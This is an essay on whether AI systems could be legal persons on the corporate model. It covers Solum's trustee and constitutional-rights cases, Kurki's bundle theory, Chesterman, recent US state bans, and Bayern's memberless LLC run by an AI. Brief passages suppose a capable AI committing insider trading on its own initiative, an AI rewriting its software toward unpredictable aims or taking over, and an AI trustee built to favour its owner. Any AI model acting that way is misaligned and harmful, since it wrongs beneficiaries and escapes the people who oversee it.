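# AI Legal Personhood on the Corporate Model: Solum, Turner, Kurki and Chesterman

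## What a legal person is, and why AI is compared with companies

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Every human being is a legal person, and so is a company, which can own a factory, sign a lease and defend a lawsuit, although nobody supposes that it feels anything. Since the early 1990s, legal scholars have asked whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could hold a similar status, and whether it would need sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad) to do so.

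Four writers have worked through the comparison at length, though they do not form a school. Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, tested it in 1992 on two imagined cases. Jacob Turner, an English barrister, made a practical case for AI personhood in 2018. Visa Kurki, a Finnish legal philosopher, analysed the parts of the concept in 2019 without recommending the status for machines. Simon Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, concluded that most legal systems could create a new category of person for AI, but that the usual arguments do not show that they should. ("Legal personality" is the common British term for legal personhood.)

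### The usual definition

Most courts and scholars use the definition above, though Kurki rejects it. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls it the orthodox theory and notes its main consequence, which is that almost anything could be a legal person if a legal person is simply a subject of rights or duties. In a 1972 case about fetuses, New York's highest court held that legal personality was "not a question of biological or 'natural' correspondence".

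Lawyers divide legal persons into two classes. A natural person is a human being, who has the status by being human. A juridical person is anything else that the law gives its own rights and duties, such as a company, a city, a church or an international organisation. Chesterman notes that most juridical persons are groups of human beings, but some are not. He cites temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador, and Liebman includes ships. Indian courts have long treated the idol in a Hindu temple as the owner of the temple's endowment, with human managers acting for it. Admiralty law lets a creditor bring a claim against a ship itself. Given such precedents, Chesterman sees little doubt that a state could give AI systems some form of personhood, and he expects that other states would then recognise it.

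Chesterman describes recognition as a legal person as binary, but the rights and duties that come with it as a spectrum. Knowing that something is a legal person therefore tells us fairly little about it. A child can own a house but cannot make most binding contracts. A company can do both but cannot vote. The United States has arguably given companies more constitutional protection than any other country, but even there they have no right against self-incrimination.

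Some bundles of rights and duties make more sense than others. Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights but no duties. One can read this as a procedural device that allows a human being to go to court on a river's behalf without first showing a personal injury. Duties without rights are harder to make work. If a legislature made an AI system liable for the harm it caused but gave it no right to own property, a victim who won damages could collect nothing from it. The legislature could have a central fund pay instead, but Chesterman points out that this would resemble compulsory insurance, and the "personality" would be a mere formality. A proposal to make AI a legal person is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which rights and duties go with the status.

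### What personhood does for a company

For companies, the bundle typically includes the capacity to own property, take on debt, enter into contracts and sue. Others can also sue the company, and a court can convict it of crimes.

Suppose three people each put £10,000 into a company that runs a bakery. The company owns the ovens, signs the lease and borrows from a bank. If a loaf makes a customer ill, she sues the company. If one of the investors dies or sells her shares, the lease and the loan carry on as before, because the company is still the party to them. If the company fails owing £50,000 more than its assets are worth, each investor loses her £10,000 but owes nothing more, and the bank and other creditors bear the £50,000 shortfall.

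That last rule, limited liability, moves the loss from the owners to the creditors, who may include the customer with food poisoning. The standard justification is that people invest more readily and start more businesses when they know the most they can lose. Chesterman describes two safeguards. The first is that a limited company must usually carry a warning in its name ("Ltd" or "LLC"), which helps a bank but is little use to someone buying bread. The second is piercing the veil, where a court sets aside the company's separate status and holds the people behind it liable. Courts do this only in limited circumstances, to prevent abuse of the corporate form. An obvious case would be an owner who moved the bakery's money into his own account just before the creditors arrived.

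Writers on AI turn to this model because everything on the list is useful to people who deal with the bakery or invest in it, and none of it depends on the bakery's having experiences. An AI system that had assets and could be sued would likewise give an injured person a defendant able to pay, although Turner and Chesterman disagree about how often victims lack one now. The comparison is weaker when it comes to investors. The bakery's investors put in the money, and a court can pursue them if necessary. An AI system has developers, owners and users, but they may not have funded it as shareholders fund a company.

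### Why companies are persons at all

Legal theorists have never agreed on why a company counts as a person, and their answers have different implications for AI. Chesterman sorts these answers into three groups.

On the aggregate theory, a company is a device that a group of people use to deal with outsiders. The three bakers could in principle limit their liability by negotiating a separate contract with each supplier and lender. The corporate form gives them the same result at lower cost. Chesterman considers this theory the least applicable to AI, and this seems right, because an AI system is not a group of people whose dealings need simplifying.

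The fiction and concession theories have separate origins, but both hold that a company is a person because the legal system chooses to make it one. In 1819 the US Supreme Court described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Legislatures grant this status to serve some policy, such as encouraging enterprise, or to keep the legal system stable and coherent. According to Chesterman, these theories match the practice of legislatures and courts more closely than rival theories do, and they could easily extend to AI, since a legislature that can create one artificial being for policy reasons can create another.

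Realists hold that a company exists as an acting entity before any law recognises it, that it does things we cannot always attribute to its members, and that the law merely acknowledges this. Some realists also regard companies as moral persons. The theory could also extend to AI, but unlike the fiction theory, it would require someone to show that the system is already an independent actor of the relevant kind. It also implies that an entity can deserve personhood. Chesterman finds the theory more popular with theorists and sociologists than with judges and legislators, and adds that the state still decides whether to grant recognition.

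The American philosopher John Dewey thought the law could do without this debate. He observed in 1926 that courts and legislators do their work without agreeing on what a person is, and that theory had more than once hindered them. He concluded that "'person' signifies what law makes it signify". Chesterman thinks Dewey was perhaps right. If so, a legislature could make AI systems legal persons whatever they are made of and whether or not they feel, but Dewey's remark gives it no reason to do so.

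### Instrumental and inherent reasons

Reasons for recognising a legal person can be instrumental or inherent, and the debate about sentience depends on this distinction. Instrumental reasons concern how personhood is useful to others. Chesterman gives two examples from the AI literature: we may need someone to blame when things go wrong, and someone to reward, for instance with ownership of an invention that no human being made. Inherent reasons concern what the entity itself is like. We recognise a newborn child as a person for this kind of reason, not because it is convenient.

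The two kinds of reason call for different evidence. To assess an instrumental argument, we would ask whether AI personhood would get victims paid, or whether it would let companies shift their risks onto a system with no money. Sentience has no direct bearing on either question. To assess an inherent argument, we would look at the system itself, and there sentience (or something close to it) may well be decisive. Either kind of reason can support the same legal right. For example, a legislature might let an AI system own money so that it could pay damages, or because it thought the system was entitled to its earnings.

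Chesterman complains that writers on AI shift from one kind of argument for legal personhood to another. They argue in instrumental terms and point to the company, but their examples feature machines that we could not tell apart from human beings. Such machines seem to deserve recognition because they resemble us, which is not a reason people give for treating companies as legal persons.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

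The best-known official proposal was purely instrumental. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider a specific legal status for robots "in the long run". At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots made autonomous decisions or dealt independently with third parties. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said in a resolution on civil liability that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the companies and other bodies that develop, supply and use the systems.

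AI systems are not legal persons under current US law. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to keep it that way, and four states have enacted them, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary critical of the trend.

Idaho was the first state to rule out legal personhood for AI. The record of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) shows that the bill passed by votes of 50 to 17 and 30 to 5. The governor signed it on 31 March 2022, and it took effect on 1 July. AI was something of an afterthought. Liebman recounts that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The section now in force, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate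 objects shall not be granted ...". A second sentence preserves the status of companies and other entities that Idaho law recognised before the law took effect.

Utah followed with a more detailed statute, in force since 1 May 2024. Under Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), a governmental entity, including a court or the legislature, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" any of eleven listed items, among them artificial intelligence, land, weather and plants. The statute defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of an individual and those of "a person other than an individual", so it rules out company-style status for AI as well as human-style status. The bill's sponsor told a committee that it identified personhood as a human being, "and that's it". However, companies are not on the list, and Liebman reads both statutes as not affecting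 them.

The other two laws are milder in form. North Dakota's, which the governor signed on 11 April 2023, amends the general definition of "person" in the state's code. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) adds a sentence excluding AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" from the definition. Liebman does not count this as a ban, because it governs how judges read a word in the code and does not forbid anyone to grant personhood. He also notes that the original bill would have denied personhood to corporations, but that this provision was dropped.

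Tennessee's 2026 law has the same form. The Senate passed it 26 to 6 on 6 April and the House passed it 93 to 2 two days later, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *SB 837*. The bill as introduced would also have defined "life" and "natural person" to exclude AI. The enacted version covers only the word "person", from which it excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine", according to the tracker's summary of the companion bill, FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. The law firm tracker Orrick's *Tennessee* lists the effective date as 23 April 2026.

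None of the four enacted texts mentions sentience, but several newer bills do. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny that any AI system has "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings", and that a Missouri bill would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities". Lack of sentience is a poor reason to deny AI every kind of personhood, since companies are not sentient either. AI Frontiers similarly criticizes the recent bills for conflating corporate and natural personhood. The sponsors have other reasons as well. The Ohio sponsor appeals to the doctrine that God made only human beings in his image, while the Oklahoma sponsor wants to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents.

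These newer bills have made little progress. Oklahoma's bill passed the House by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but another tracker, Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026), lists no action on it after 21 April. In November, Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported that Ohio lawmakers were likely to miss their December deadline for AI legislation, which would presumably leave House Bill 469 unpassed. New proposals continue to appear, and not only from conservatives. In September, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic representative in Kentucky, announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

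These laws have little immediate effect because AI systems had no rights or duties to lose. According to AI Frontiers' analysis, they mainly prevent judges from recognising AI personhood through case law. It is not clear that judges were about to do so. On 28 January 2026 a Hawaii appeals court ruled in a six-page decision that elephants are not persons, a question that the property-law blog inversecondemnation's *Hawaii Court of Appeals* (2026) thought needed almost no discussion. The group that brought that case, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), is also challenging Utah's statute, on the ground that a legislature may not dictate legal conclusions to the courts. That suit was still pending in June 2026. The Regulatory Review essay describes such laws as closing the question permanently, which seems too strong because a later legislature can repeal any of them.

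The laws also leave open the possibility of an AI system operating through a company. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that someone could form a limited liability company, add an AI system as a member and then resign, leaving a company with no human members. Chesterman calls the necessary reading of US law "somewhat tortured", and a statute denying personhood to AI may well prevent the system from becoming a member. But the enacted laws do not address who or what may run a company that human beings own, and such a company is already a legal person. Linda Halsey, writing in the *Idaho Law Review* in 2024, argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because the state refuses personhood to an AI system while recognising the personhood of a company that operates through one.

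## Solum: an AI as trustee, and an AI claiming constitutional rights

Solum (1992) asked in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* whether an AI could become a legal person. He granted that the question was theoretical, since no program at the time could do anything that would force a court to consider it. His purpose was partly philosophical. People had argued for decades about whether a machine could think, and Solum suspected that much of the argument made no practical difference. He therefore turned it into two legal questions: could an AI serve as a trustee, and could it claim individual rights under the US Constitution?

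Solum's essay refers throughout to two older thought experiments. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human. The machine succeeds if it fools questioners about half the time. The philosopher John Searle replied with the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rule book. When pages of Chinese come in, he looks up the characters by their shape and sends out the characters the book prescribes. People outside believe that someone in the room understands Chinese, but he does not. Searle concluded that a computer, which also handles symbols by their form, cannot understand anything merely by running a program.

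### From software to trustee

In a trust, one person holds property for the benefit of another. Suppose a woman leaves $500,000 in shares to a bank, with instructions to pay the income to her husband for life and then divide the capital between her children. She is the settlor, the bank is the trustee, and the husband and children are the beneficiaries. The bank legally owns the shares, but it must manage them for the family with reasonable care and skill, and it is liable for losses if it does not.

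Solum imagines software taking over this work in three stages. At first the program places investment orders, sends out payments and files the tax return, while a human trustee makes the final investment decisions and checks that the program has followed the terms of the trust. Later the program outperforms human investors, and settlors begin to require trustees to follow its advice. The human trustee now signs documents for thousands of trusts and spends almost no time on any of them unless someone sues. In the third stage a settlor decides not to have a human trustee. He may want to save the trustee's fee, or he may be concerned that human trustees sometimes embezzle money, or overrule the program and make bad investments.

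The Second Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American law, allowed human beings, governments and corporations to serve as trustees, so a trustee need not be human. Solum thought that having an owner should not disqualify an AI either, since shareholders own corporations. But he did not think the comparison with corporations settled whether an AI could serve, because corporations have human directors and officers. For him, the first question was whether the AI is competent, and he considered two reasons to doubt that it is.

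### Liability and punishment

One objection to an AI trustee is that it could not pay for its mistakes. A human trustee who invests carelessly has to make good the loss, but an AI has no money. Solum suggests that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could. Personhood would give it the legal capacity to make the contract, and its fees could cover the premiums. Insurance is therefore a fairly good answer, in cases of negligence, to the problem of a defendant that has duties but no property.

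Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, however, and nobody can jail a program. Courts can punish every existing kind of trustee, so perhaps an AI should be disqualified because it can't be punished. Solum thinks this depends on why we punish. If the purpose is deterrence, he sees no difficulty, because the system he has in mind is incapable of stealing, which is a reason to prefer it to a human trustee. If we punish people because they deserve it, punishing a trust program seems to make no sense, but one could reply that on this theory the program should go unpunished. He says much the same about the view that punishment teaches the public to take a trustee's duties seriously. Switching off a program would not teach anyone that, so on this view there is no reason to do it.

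Solum is not wholly satisfied with these replies. We connect human competence with responsibility and desert, and he calls this a "deep problem" for the AI trustee. He adds that the same problem arises for companies, since it is far from certain that a company can deserve punishment.

*From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, a 2016 essay that revisits both of Solum's cases, suggests that the worry about punishment may come from thinking too much in human terms. People need incentives to behave well, but engineers can modify a faulty program directly, disconnect it or delete it without a backup. These measures would protect future beneficiaries but would not satisfy someone who thinks a thief deserves to suffer.

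### Bonds, fairness and lawsuits

The other doubt about competence is that a trustee needs judgment, and following rules, however elaborate, may not amount to judgment. Solum takes an example from the Restatement in which a settlor tells his trustee to invest in Imperial Russian government bonds, but a revolution follows and the new government repudiates them. A court would direct the trustee not to buy the bonds, whereas a program might keep buying them because their prices were low.

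Careful drafting could reduce this risk, but no settlor can anticipate everything. The terms could also hand the trust to a human when the AI cannot carry them out, but the AI would then have to recognise that something important had changed. The only full solution is an AI that handles new situations as people do. That requires solving the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of getting a program to identify which facts matter in a new situation. Solum thought such an ability was "not on the immediate horizon".

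Trustees must also balance the interests of different beneficiaries fairly. In the example above, the husband might fall ill and need more income, which the bank could provide only by choosing investments that grow less for the children. The problem doesn't arise in trusts with a single beneficiary, and a settlor could instruct the trustee to refuse all such requests. Solum concedes that an AI would need something like a sense of fairness to manage other trusts.

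In a lawsuit, the trustee also has to decide whether to settle and notice when the trust's own lawyers are doing unnecessary work. Solum warns against romanticising human trustees, who often make bad decisions in litigation and sometimes let legal fees consume the entire fund. He also lists ways around the difficulty: the trust could end automatically if anyone sued, a human could take over during the case, or the AI could rely on its lawyers' advice.

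With enough such devices, even a fairly simple program could manage a simple trust. Solum thinks the law would still exclude it, because he distinguishes practical competence, the ability to do the work, from legal capacity, the law's permission to try. In trust law, legal capacity is all or nothing. Solum could find no category of limited-purpose trustee, so anyone who may be the trustee of a simple trust may also be the trustee of the most complex one. Before any AI could qualify, therefore, at least some AIs would have to be able to deal with novelty, fairness and litigation in general. This is a high standard, but lower than Turing's, because a trustee does not have to be able to talk about baseball or baking.

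A legislature could create a limited-purpose AI trustee, and Solum sees some advantage in lower costs and less theft. But he would not allow an AI to serve if it left the trust without help whenever an unexpected lawsuit arrived.

A final objection is that if a human being stands ready to make the difficult decisions, she is the real trustee. Solum replies that the concept of a trustee has no essence apart from the purposes for which we use it. If an AI runs thousands of trusts and calls on a human being in only a few, it would be odd to call her the real trustee of the others, which she has never dealt with. Similarly, if a settlor appoints a friend as trustee and they agree that a lawyer will replace him if there is litigation, the friend is the trustee until that happens. The reply seems right for backups who rarely act, but it would be much less convincing if the human being had to step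 in every month.

### An AI that sues for its freedom

Solum's other case is set further in the future, when AIs drive cars, manage factories and write best-selling novels, and people deal with them every day as independent, intelligent beings. One AI claims to be a person, and its lawyer sues its owner under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

Some constitutional rights for AIs would be easy to justify because they would benefit humans. For example, free speech for AIs might give people more useful information. Solum sets such instrumental reasons aside and asks whether we should give an AI constitutional rights for its own sake.

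Solum concludes that the constitutional rights of companies give no positive support to constitutional rights for AIs. American companies have constitutional rights, including free speech and protection against the taking of their property without compensation. But a company may be only a "placeholder" for the rights of natural persons. If the government seizes a company's factory, for example, the shareholders lose money. Solum acknowledges that this view is controversial, and someone who thought that companies had moral standing of their own would resist it. If the view is accepted, an AI that wants freedom for its own sake has to base its claim on its own characteristics.

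One objection is that only human beings should have constitutional rights. Solum compares this to the slave owner's claim that slaves could have no rights because they were not white. But he admits he has no answer to someone who holds that being human is the fundamental reason for protecting people. Others may fear that AIs with rights might take over. Solum replies that if the danger is real, we should not build them in the first place.

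*From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* adds a more recent version of that fear. An AI that rewrote its own software might develop aims nobody could predict. Human legal institutions serve human ends, so the AI's claim to human rights might weaken as it became more intelligent.

Another response is that an AI belongs to whoever made it. Solum decides that this argument adds nothing, because nobody should own an AI that is entitled to be treated as a person. The argument rests on John Locke's view that people own what they produce by their labour, since AIs are products of labour. But parents, in a sense, make their children and do not own them, and we would not enslave a human being whom scientists had assembled from raw chemicals.

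### Six things an AI might lack

Solum spends the most time on the argument that AIs would lack something essential to being a person, which a computer could at best simulate. He examines six things they might lack: a soul, consciousness, intentionality, feelings, interests and free will.

Solum rejects the arguments about souls and interests on political grounds. He thinks that in a society whose members disagree deeply about religion and the good life, officials must give reasons that all citizens could accept as reasonable. A claim about souls fails this test. So does the claim that an AI has no interests because it cannot enjoy meals or bring up children. That claim presupposes one view of a good life, and an AI might say that its own good was different.

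The argument about consciousness is harder to dismiss. The general debate about AI can set consciousness aside, because a machine could pass Turing's test whether or not it was conscious. Solum says that a court hearing the Thirteenth Amendment case could not evade the question, which is whether the AI "could experience its life as a good to itself". If it could not, there seems to be no reason to give it constitutional rights for its own sake. This condition is close to sentience, but it also requires self-awareness, which a mouse in pain may not have. It also qualifies what Solum says about interests. A court need not decide what a good life consists of, but the AI must be able to have some good of its own.

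Solum imagines the AI testifying at trial that it is conscious. The owner's lawyer calls it a zombie that only acts as if it were aware. The AI's lawyer answers that we can't directly observe other people's consciousness either, so we infer it from what they say and do. Solum thinks there is a presumption against the AI because, so far as we know, only brains have produced consciousness, but its behaviour counts as evidence in its favour. He expects jurors would rely heavily on their own dealings with AIs outside the courtroom.

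Solum treats the remaining three in much the same way. Intentionality, in the philosophers' sense, is the property of being about something, as a belief about the weather is. Searle thought a program must lack it. Solum predicts that judges and juries would have little patience with Searle's Chinese Room argument if they were used to taking the intentional stance towards AIs, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. People would already be saying that the car "knows all the good shortcuts". A thermostat would not persuade anyone that it had intentionality, but a machine with complex, human-like behaviour might. Kurki later uses the idea of the intentional stance for a different purpose.

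Solum reports an unresolved scientific dispute over whether human emotion depends on hormones that no computer has or is a control system that any mind with several goals needs. He also doubts that personhood requires emotion, since Kant held that all rational beings are persons. He gives the capacity for pleasure and pain, the core of sentience, only a paragraph, as a variation on the argument about emotion.

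Human actions have causes too, and Solum thinks the most plausible view of free will is that an action is free if conscious reasoning and deliberation cause it. An AI's actions could meet that condition. He considers a device with a red button marked "Obey" that overrides an AI's decisions. An AI controlled by such a device would have lost something important, as would a person with a similar implant. But the possibility of such a device would not deprive other AIs of free will, any more than the possibility of the implant would deprive other people of theirs.

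### When science should outweigh behaviour

Solum would settle these last four points by experience. He thinks that if we have good practical reasons to treat AIs as conscious beings with intentions and feelings, insisting that none of this is real means little. He answers the objection that a simulated earthquake is not an earthquake by arguing that an AI that passed the Turing Test could actually take a person's place as a trustee, whereas nobody can ride a simulated wave on a real surfboard.

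Solum then concedes that if scientists had a well-confirmed theory of consciousness, and someone built an AI to produce only the outward signs of it, we would have good reason not to treat that AI as conscious, however convincing it was and however used to it we had become. But if an AI's behaviour and inner workings both pointed to consciousness, the case that it was conscious would be very strong. Solum thinks Searle was wrong to assume that we already know enough to rule out a conscious AI.

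The concession matters more now than it did in 1992. Language models learn from human writing, so we should expect them to talk like conscious beings whether or not they are conscious. A jury that relied mainly on conversation would have weak evidence.

Solum concludes that we lack the resources for a theory of personhood, and that thinking about AI helps to explain why fetuses, patients in a permanent vegetative state and whales are such difficult cases. Nearly all the persons we have met are normal human beings, these cases lack the usual behavioural evidence, and we have no confirmed theory of the brain to use instead. He wants judges to avoid grand theories and says that the question about AI cannot be answered until daily life makes it urgent. Where there is no common ground, he wants judges to fall back on respect for those who "mutually recognize one another as fellow citizens". This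 would not help an AI much, since people would be disagreeing about whether to recognise it.

He returned to the subject in *Personhood* (2004), an introduction for law students in the Legal Theory Lexicon. He describes companies as legal persons but not moral persons, and asks what might make a life form "(or even a robot)" a moral person. He suggests intelligence, autonomy, communication and self-awareness as possibilities, without choosing between them. He doesn't mention the capacity for pleasure and pain, but says his list is incomplete.

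### Is doing the job enough?

Solum's main conclusion is that the two cases call for different questions. For a trustee, we should ask whether an AI can do the job, and asking whether it has an inner life is not useful. For an AI that claims rights for its own sake, competence is not enough and its mental life matters. Zhaoyi Li, writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2024), similarly judges AI in corporate governance by whether it can achieve the aims that the law gives the role. By contrast, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* combines the two questions by pairing its denial of sentience with a ban on legal personhood of any kind.

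Competence may not be all a trustee needs. Solum's replies to the two doubts about competence apply to different kinds of AI. A simple program cannot steal, but it also lacks the general competence that trust law demands. Solum concedes in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by collecting inside information from other AIs and trading on it. The claim that an AI cannot steal is therefore least reassuring for an AI capable enough to be a trustee.

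Questions of deterrence and desert then arise again. If a trustee must be able to deserve punishment, it matters whether the AI is a moral agent, and its inner life may be relevant to that. The law does not seem to require this of trustees, since companies can serve. But a company has human directors whom a court can punish, while in Solum's third stage the AI alone makes the decisions. Competence seems sufficient only if we are content with compensation and correction, or if a human remains answerable for serious wrongdoing.

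Brown, in *AI and trusteeship* (2025), goes further and argues that English trust law presupposes a human conscience. He cites a 1726 case in which a landlord refused to renew a lease for a child, and the child's trustee took the lease himself. The court made the trustee hand over the profits, even though the child could not have had the lease. An AI that wanted nothing for itself would not face that temptation. But its owner might, and could design it to favour the owner's investment products, so a court would still need to watch for conflicts of interest.

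Brown also doubts that AI has the necessary judgment. In a 1987 case, a man entitled to 46/80ths of a trust's shares in a hotel company asked the trustees to transfer them to him. The court refused to allow it because a controlling stake is worth more per share, so he would have received more than 46/80ths of the value. Brown says such decisions are beyond current AI, but he reports no test. His claim is hard to believe in 2026, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) describes agents that adapt to complex information and can run indefinitely on work such as email or accounting. Much of what Solum thought remote has arrived, but this does not show that an agent could run a family's trust unsupervised for thirty years.

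Even so, no jurisdiction appears to let an AI serve as a trustee. Brown explains that an AI cannot be a trustee in England because it is not a legal person. Trustees may delegate some of their functions under the Trustee Act 2000, but he reads the Act as presupposing that the delegate is also a legal person. Brown's account of the present law is accurate, but it does not show that Parliament should keep that law. He also discusses Anselmo Reyes's view that an AI could become an acceptable trustee with human "protectors" to assist it.

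The answer seems to be the same under American law. Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, notes that most states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks, to be trustees. Murphy, a trusts lawyer, wants to train an AI on a settlor's emails, texts and journals so that after her death it can decide as she would have. To get around the restriction on trustees, he proposes appointing a limited liability company whose operating agreement requires its human manager to follow the AI's directions. This is essentially Solum's second stage with a company added. Murphy describes the manager as a safeguard against the AI's errors, but the manager can be one only if the agreement also allows her to refuse the AI's directions.

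## Kurki: personhood taken apart into separate powers and protections

In *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2019) wants to better structure the debate over whether AI systems should be legal persons, but he takes no side in it. He begins with the definition that most people in the debate share. His chapter on machines, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, applies the theory he also uses to explain the status of animals, slaves, children and companies.

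### Rights without personhood

Kurki calls the usual definition of a legal person the Orthodox View. In its loosest version, anything that holds a legal right or bears a legal duty is a legal person. A stricter version requires both. In 2014, a New York court relied on the stricter version when it refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear duties. Kurki (2023) points out in *Legal Personhood* that this version would also exclude infants. Lawyers in continental Europe usually prefer a third version, in which a legal person is anything with the capacity to hold rights.

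His main objection depends on the interest theory of rights, which he favours. You hold a claim-right when someone else owes you a duty, and on the interest theory they owe it to you if it serves your interests. Laws against cruelty impose duties that serve the interests of animals, so animals already hold some claim-rights. Slaves in the American South had similar protections and could appeal against criminal convictions. The loosest version of the Orthodox View would make all of them legal persons, yet lawyers classify animals as property and classified slaves the same way. Kurki thinks these legal classifications are correct, so he rejects the definition.

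He makes the same point about machines with an imagined statute. Suppose people come to believe that humanlike household robots feel pain, and the legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act forbidding certain acts of gratuitous cruelty towards them. If the robots matter morally for their own sake, they now hold claim-rights, and on the loosest definition they are persons. But a family could still buy one, sell it or switch it off for good. Kurki thinks the robots would probably qualify as persons if nobody could own them and the law protected them widely, for instance by treating an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide. If he is right, a state such as Idaho, which denies personhood to AI, could pass the Act without contradicting itself, though a court that took the Orthodox View might see a conflict.

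### The bundle

Kurki's alternative is the Bundle Theory, which treats personhood much as lawyers often treat ownership, as a set of separate elements. A landlord cannot move into her house while a tenant is renting it, but she still owns it because she keeps most of the other elements of ownership. Kurki calls the elements of personhood incidents, and a legal person need not have all of them.

The passive incidents require no action by the person who has them. The law protects a newborn girl's life, liberty and body. She can own property and benefit from contracts that others make in her name, and nobody can own her. If someone injures her, a representative can sue on her behalf, and a criminal court can recognise her as the victim. The active incidents are legal powers and responsibility. An adult of sound mind can make her own contracts and decide for herself whether to sue, and she must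 answer for her crimes and for the damage she causes.

An entity can have some of the incidents of personhood without the others, so personhood has no sharp boundary. American slaves were not persons for most purposes, but courts could convict them of crimes. A medieval outlaw lost the law's protection without becoming anyone's property, so he was neither a person nor a thing.

Kurki distinguishes three contexts in which people ask about AI personhood, and different incidents matter in each. In the commercial context, where an AI might trade or sign contracts, the important incidents are owning property, holding contractual rights and having the power to make contracts. The responsibility context concerns whether the AI itself should answer for harm. To do so, it would need to bear legal duties, and it would also need to own property if it had to pay compensation.

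The third context concerns ultimate value, Kurki's term for mattering morally for one's own sake. He closely connects this moral standing with sentience, which is a psychological capacity. He has argued that legal persons are mainly sentient beings and organised groups, and that AI systems may also qualify.

Only an AI of ultimate value, meaning one that matters for its own sake, could be a purely passive person, as an infant is. An infant has no active role in law, so her legal personhood consists entirely of what others owe her, and they can owe her something because she matters. If an AI had neither ultimate value nor an active role, nobody could wrong it and its personhood would serve no purpose. An AI without ultimate value could be a person only because it can bear duties or manage assets and contracts.

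### Contracts without understanding

Kurki assumes for the sake of argument that someone will eventually build a "strong" AI, by which he means one that can act like a human being in the relevant respects. In his view, whether such a system really thinks does not matter for most legal purposes.

Suppose an AI orders flour from a miller every week and agrees to pay within thirty days. The miller needs to be confident that the AI will keep money ready for the bill now that it has agreed to pay. She can take the intentional stance and treat it as a customer that means to pay, whether or not it felt anything when it agreed. Kurki uses this idea to explain why jurors in a contract case would not need to decide whether an AI has a mind. Solum had used it to predict when jurors would accept that an AI has one. Kurki allows that a moral promise may require the right mental states, but he is sure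 that a legal contract does not.

The argument seems right. A system that a customer could easily talk out of its commitments would be a poor party to a contract, even if it were sentient. Kurki reasons similarly about punishment, which could deter an AI that took penalties into account in pursuing its goals.

### Separateness and independency

Suppose Mary sets up a one-person company called Mary Inc. She can now own things and sign contracts under either her own name or the company's. Kurki calls the set of assets, debts and contracts under each name a legal platform. Limited liability normally stops the company's creditors from taking her house.

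Kurki thinks it is too crude to ask, as writers on AI commonly do, whether the law should treat a system as a tool, a representative or a legal person, because that question conflates separateness with independency. Separateness is the extent to which the AI's platform is cut off from its owner's. Independency is the extent to which the AI can make binding decisions without supervision. A teenager, for example, has separate savings that her father's creditors cannot touch, but she is not fully independent because he, as her guardian, has some control over how she spends them.

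Kurki gives each dimension three levels. His main examples fall as follows:

| Arrangement | Separateness | Independency |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's trading program | None: it trades with the bank's money | None: every trade counts as the bank's own |
| An AI acting as the bank's representative | None, or partial if the AI itself can be liable to outsiders | Limited: the bank may not be bound if the AI exceeds its authority |
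| A subsidiary that the bank owns and an AI runs | Partial: the bank can end the arrangement | Limited if a board can cancel trades, full if the bank stays out of them |
| A company with no members, run by an AI | Total and irrevocable | Full |

Suppose the AI loses £8 million in an afternoon. If it is a tool, the bank owes the full amount, however foolish the trades were. If it is a representative with authority to trade only up to £1 million, the bank might not be liable for the larger trades. The other side could then recover from the AI only if the AI owned assets. If it runs a subsidiary into which the bank has put £5 million, the bank loses that sum and the subsidiary's creditors bear the other £3 million. If the company has no members, creditors have no owner to pursue, even if a court is willing to pierce the corporate veil.

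### A company with no members

The last row of the table comes from the work of Shawn Bayern, who argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) that a contract can give legal effect to any observable state of a process. Two people can make a payment depend on tomorrow's temperature or on the output of a program. An American limited liability company (LLC) runs on such a contract, its operating agreement, and the law lets the members write almost anything into it.

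Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure in four steps. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company will take whatever actions an AI system chooses. She transfers the system's hardware and any intellectual property in it to the company. Then she withdraws. In this version the AI never becomes a member, so a law barring AI systems from membership would not by itself prevent this arrangement.

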